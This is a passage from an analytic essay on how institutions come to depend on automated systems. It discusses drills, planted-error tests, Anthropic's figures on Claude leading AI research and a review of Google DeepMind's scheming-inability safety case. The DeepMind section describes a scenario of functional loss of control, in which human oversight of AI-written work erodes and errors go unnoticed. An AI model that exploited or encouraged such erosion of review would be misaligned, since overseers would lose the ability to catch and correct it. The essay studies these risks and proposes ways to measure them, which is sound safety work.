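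Such tests are expensive and can be dangerous. A hospital that turns off its electronic records may delay someone's treatment. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a fallback test, in which staff were checking whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators started. To go ahead with the test, they kept the reactor in an unstable state, and it exploded.

Managers may decide against a test even if nobody would be hurt, because the expected benefit shrinks as the system becomes more reliable. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its staff can no longer manage without a certain system. A drill would settle the question, and the hospital could then retrain the staff if necessary. If the system fails on one day in 1,000, it fails about 0.365 times a year. If a failure with no fallback does harm *H*, the drill prevents an average of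 0.5 × 0.365 × *H*, or about 0.18*H*, over the next year. If the system fails on only one day in 10,000, the benefit is about 0.018*H*. Without a drill, the hospital with the more reliable system also has only a tenth as many chances to learn whether its staff can manage.

Drills tend to make a fallback look better than it is. Staff usually know a drill is coming, managers choose a quiet day, and extra people stand by. A drill that simulates an outage also tests a failure that is easier to notice than a wrong answer. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had difficulty because nobody had told them their alarms were off. They might have done well in a drill that began with that announcement.

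Testing for silent failures requires planting errors and seeing whether anyone catches them. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. A benefits office could have its software produce a few wrong decisions and count how many the clerks stopped, as long as it corrected the rest before they reached a claimant. This would measure *q* far better than counting how many cases the clerks checked.

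### How much of its own work an AI developer automates

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their AI development their own models do. Outsiders can't easily measure this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests of what models can do don't show how much the models speed up AI development, and that measuring the speedup takes direct evidence from inside a developer.

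In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from under 1 percent in February. It comes from an index that grades work by level of automation, in which "leads" refers to level AL4, where people still supervise. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had done the rating.

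Whether a model leads a piece of work is a better indicator of effective control than the share of code it writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that share in 2026, but a person may decide what every line should do and let the model type it. If the ratings are consistent, the index could show within a few months when control of a kind of work passed to the model. The FAA never had a comparable record for manual flying.

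But a share of work is not a test of load. Two invented companies illustrate the difference:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model leads, out of 100 | 26 | 5 |
| Of those, tasks where people could catch an error or take over in time | 25 | 0 |
| Tasks for which the model is load-bearing | 1 | 5 |

Company A has automated five times as much work as Company B, but Company B depends on its model for five times as many tasks that nobody else could take over. The tasks also differ in importance, which the percentage of work automated doesn't show. If the model stopped drafting research summaries, a company would lose some time. If it wrote the software that monitors other models for dangerous behavior, and nobody else understood that software, an error could go unnoticed for as long as the software was in use.

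Another difficulty is that having models rate the work is itself a transfer to automation, since people would otherwise have had to do the rating. A model might overrate or underrate how much Claude contributed, though the trend could still be roughly right if the model made the same kind of error every month. To check the ratings, people could rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's answers.

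The most useful published clue about load comes from The Next Web, which reported that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, people's capacity to review it became the constraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing and reviewing a program each take five hours. If a model makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 5.5, and review takes up 91 percent of it. Almost any further time savings would have to come from reviewing less or reviewing faster. Reviewers are also the people most likely to catch the model's mistakes, so the pressure for efficiency that Rasmussen described would now fall mainly on the check on those mistakes. This suggests measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch as the amount of code grows, though it does not show that Anthropic has weakened its reviews.

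### A warning about drift at Google DeepMind

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reliance on models could weaken that fallback at another developer. It reviews the safety case Google DeepMind published for a model it used internally. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a passage on organizational drift, the reviewers describe how teams might start by using AI for low-risk jobs such as testing code or writing documentation, then give it more freedom and check it less as it built up a record of good work. The model would take over tasks from senior engineers, and eventually it might write most new software or run large parts of AI research.

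The reviewers call the result a functional loss of control, and they think it could happen with a model that has no harmful aims. To control a system, people have to understand its state and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. People would understand less as the model did more, and might no longer recognize an error. Existing safety checks might also become unsuitable for software that nobody fully understood.

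This account applies the right standard, which is whether people could still notice and correct a failure. But it is a scenario, not a finding about Google DeepMind. The reviewers judge it "highly plausible" if oversight isn't strong, citing well-documented drift in other industries. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of it comes from investigations that began after an accident. The reviewers don't measure how well Google's engineers understand the code their models write, or specify how much understanding would be too little. The company could start measuring this now by asking engineers to explain or repair a sample of that code without the model's help.

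Barkett and colleagues proposed identifying when developers changed their safety policies, to look for normalization of deviance. Regularly testing the developers' engineers would be more direct, because a company could leave its policy unchanged while its staff lost the ability to carry it out.

### Can naming a dependence license it?

Some critics worry that once an institution officially records a dependence, it may feel free to keep it. NASA did something like this with the shuttle's booster joints. It had classified each joint as having a backup seal, but in December 1982, just over three years before the Challenger disaster, it changed the classification to acknowledge that the backup might not work and that a single failure could destroy the vehicle. The following March, NASA approved a waiver that accepted this weakness in the design and let the shuttle keep flying.

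Designated suppliers might likewise use their status as a recommendation, and banks might prefer them because regulators oversee them. The British authorities seem to have anticipated this, since the Bank of England's rules include a chapter on suppliers referring to their oversight or designation. But even if no supplier advertised its status, a bank might become less vigilant, as people did in the experiments on shared monitoring.

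Designating AI companies carries a similar risk. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that a parliamentary committee thinks that, as financial firms use more AI, the government may need to designate specific AI companies as critical third parties. A bank that had hesitated to rely on one company's model might then treat the designation as permission to do so.

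The objection is strong against a label that requires no action. NASA's new classification did not require anyone to fix the joint before the next flight, and the waiver had no expiry date to force the agency to reconsider. Google's operators, by contrast, kept shutting Chubby off, so a team that knew it depended on Chubby could not just accept the dependence and carry on. The British regime falls between the two. Suppliers must test themselves every year and report what they could not withstand, but a poor result does not automatically limit how many banks may use them.

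A dependence might grow more slowly without official approval, though leaving it unnamed would not shrink it. EU firms keep registers of the suppliers they use, which could help settle whether it does grow more slowly. The authorities could use them to compare how much business moved to the 19 designated companies after November 2025 with how much moved to similar companies that narrowly missed the list.
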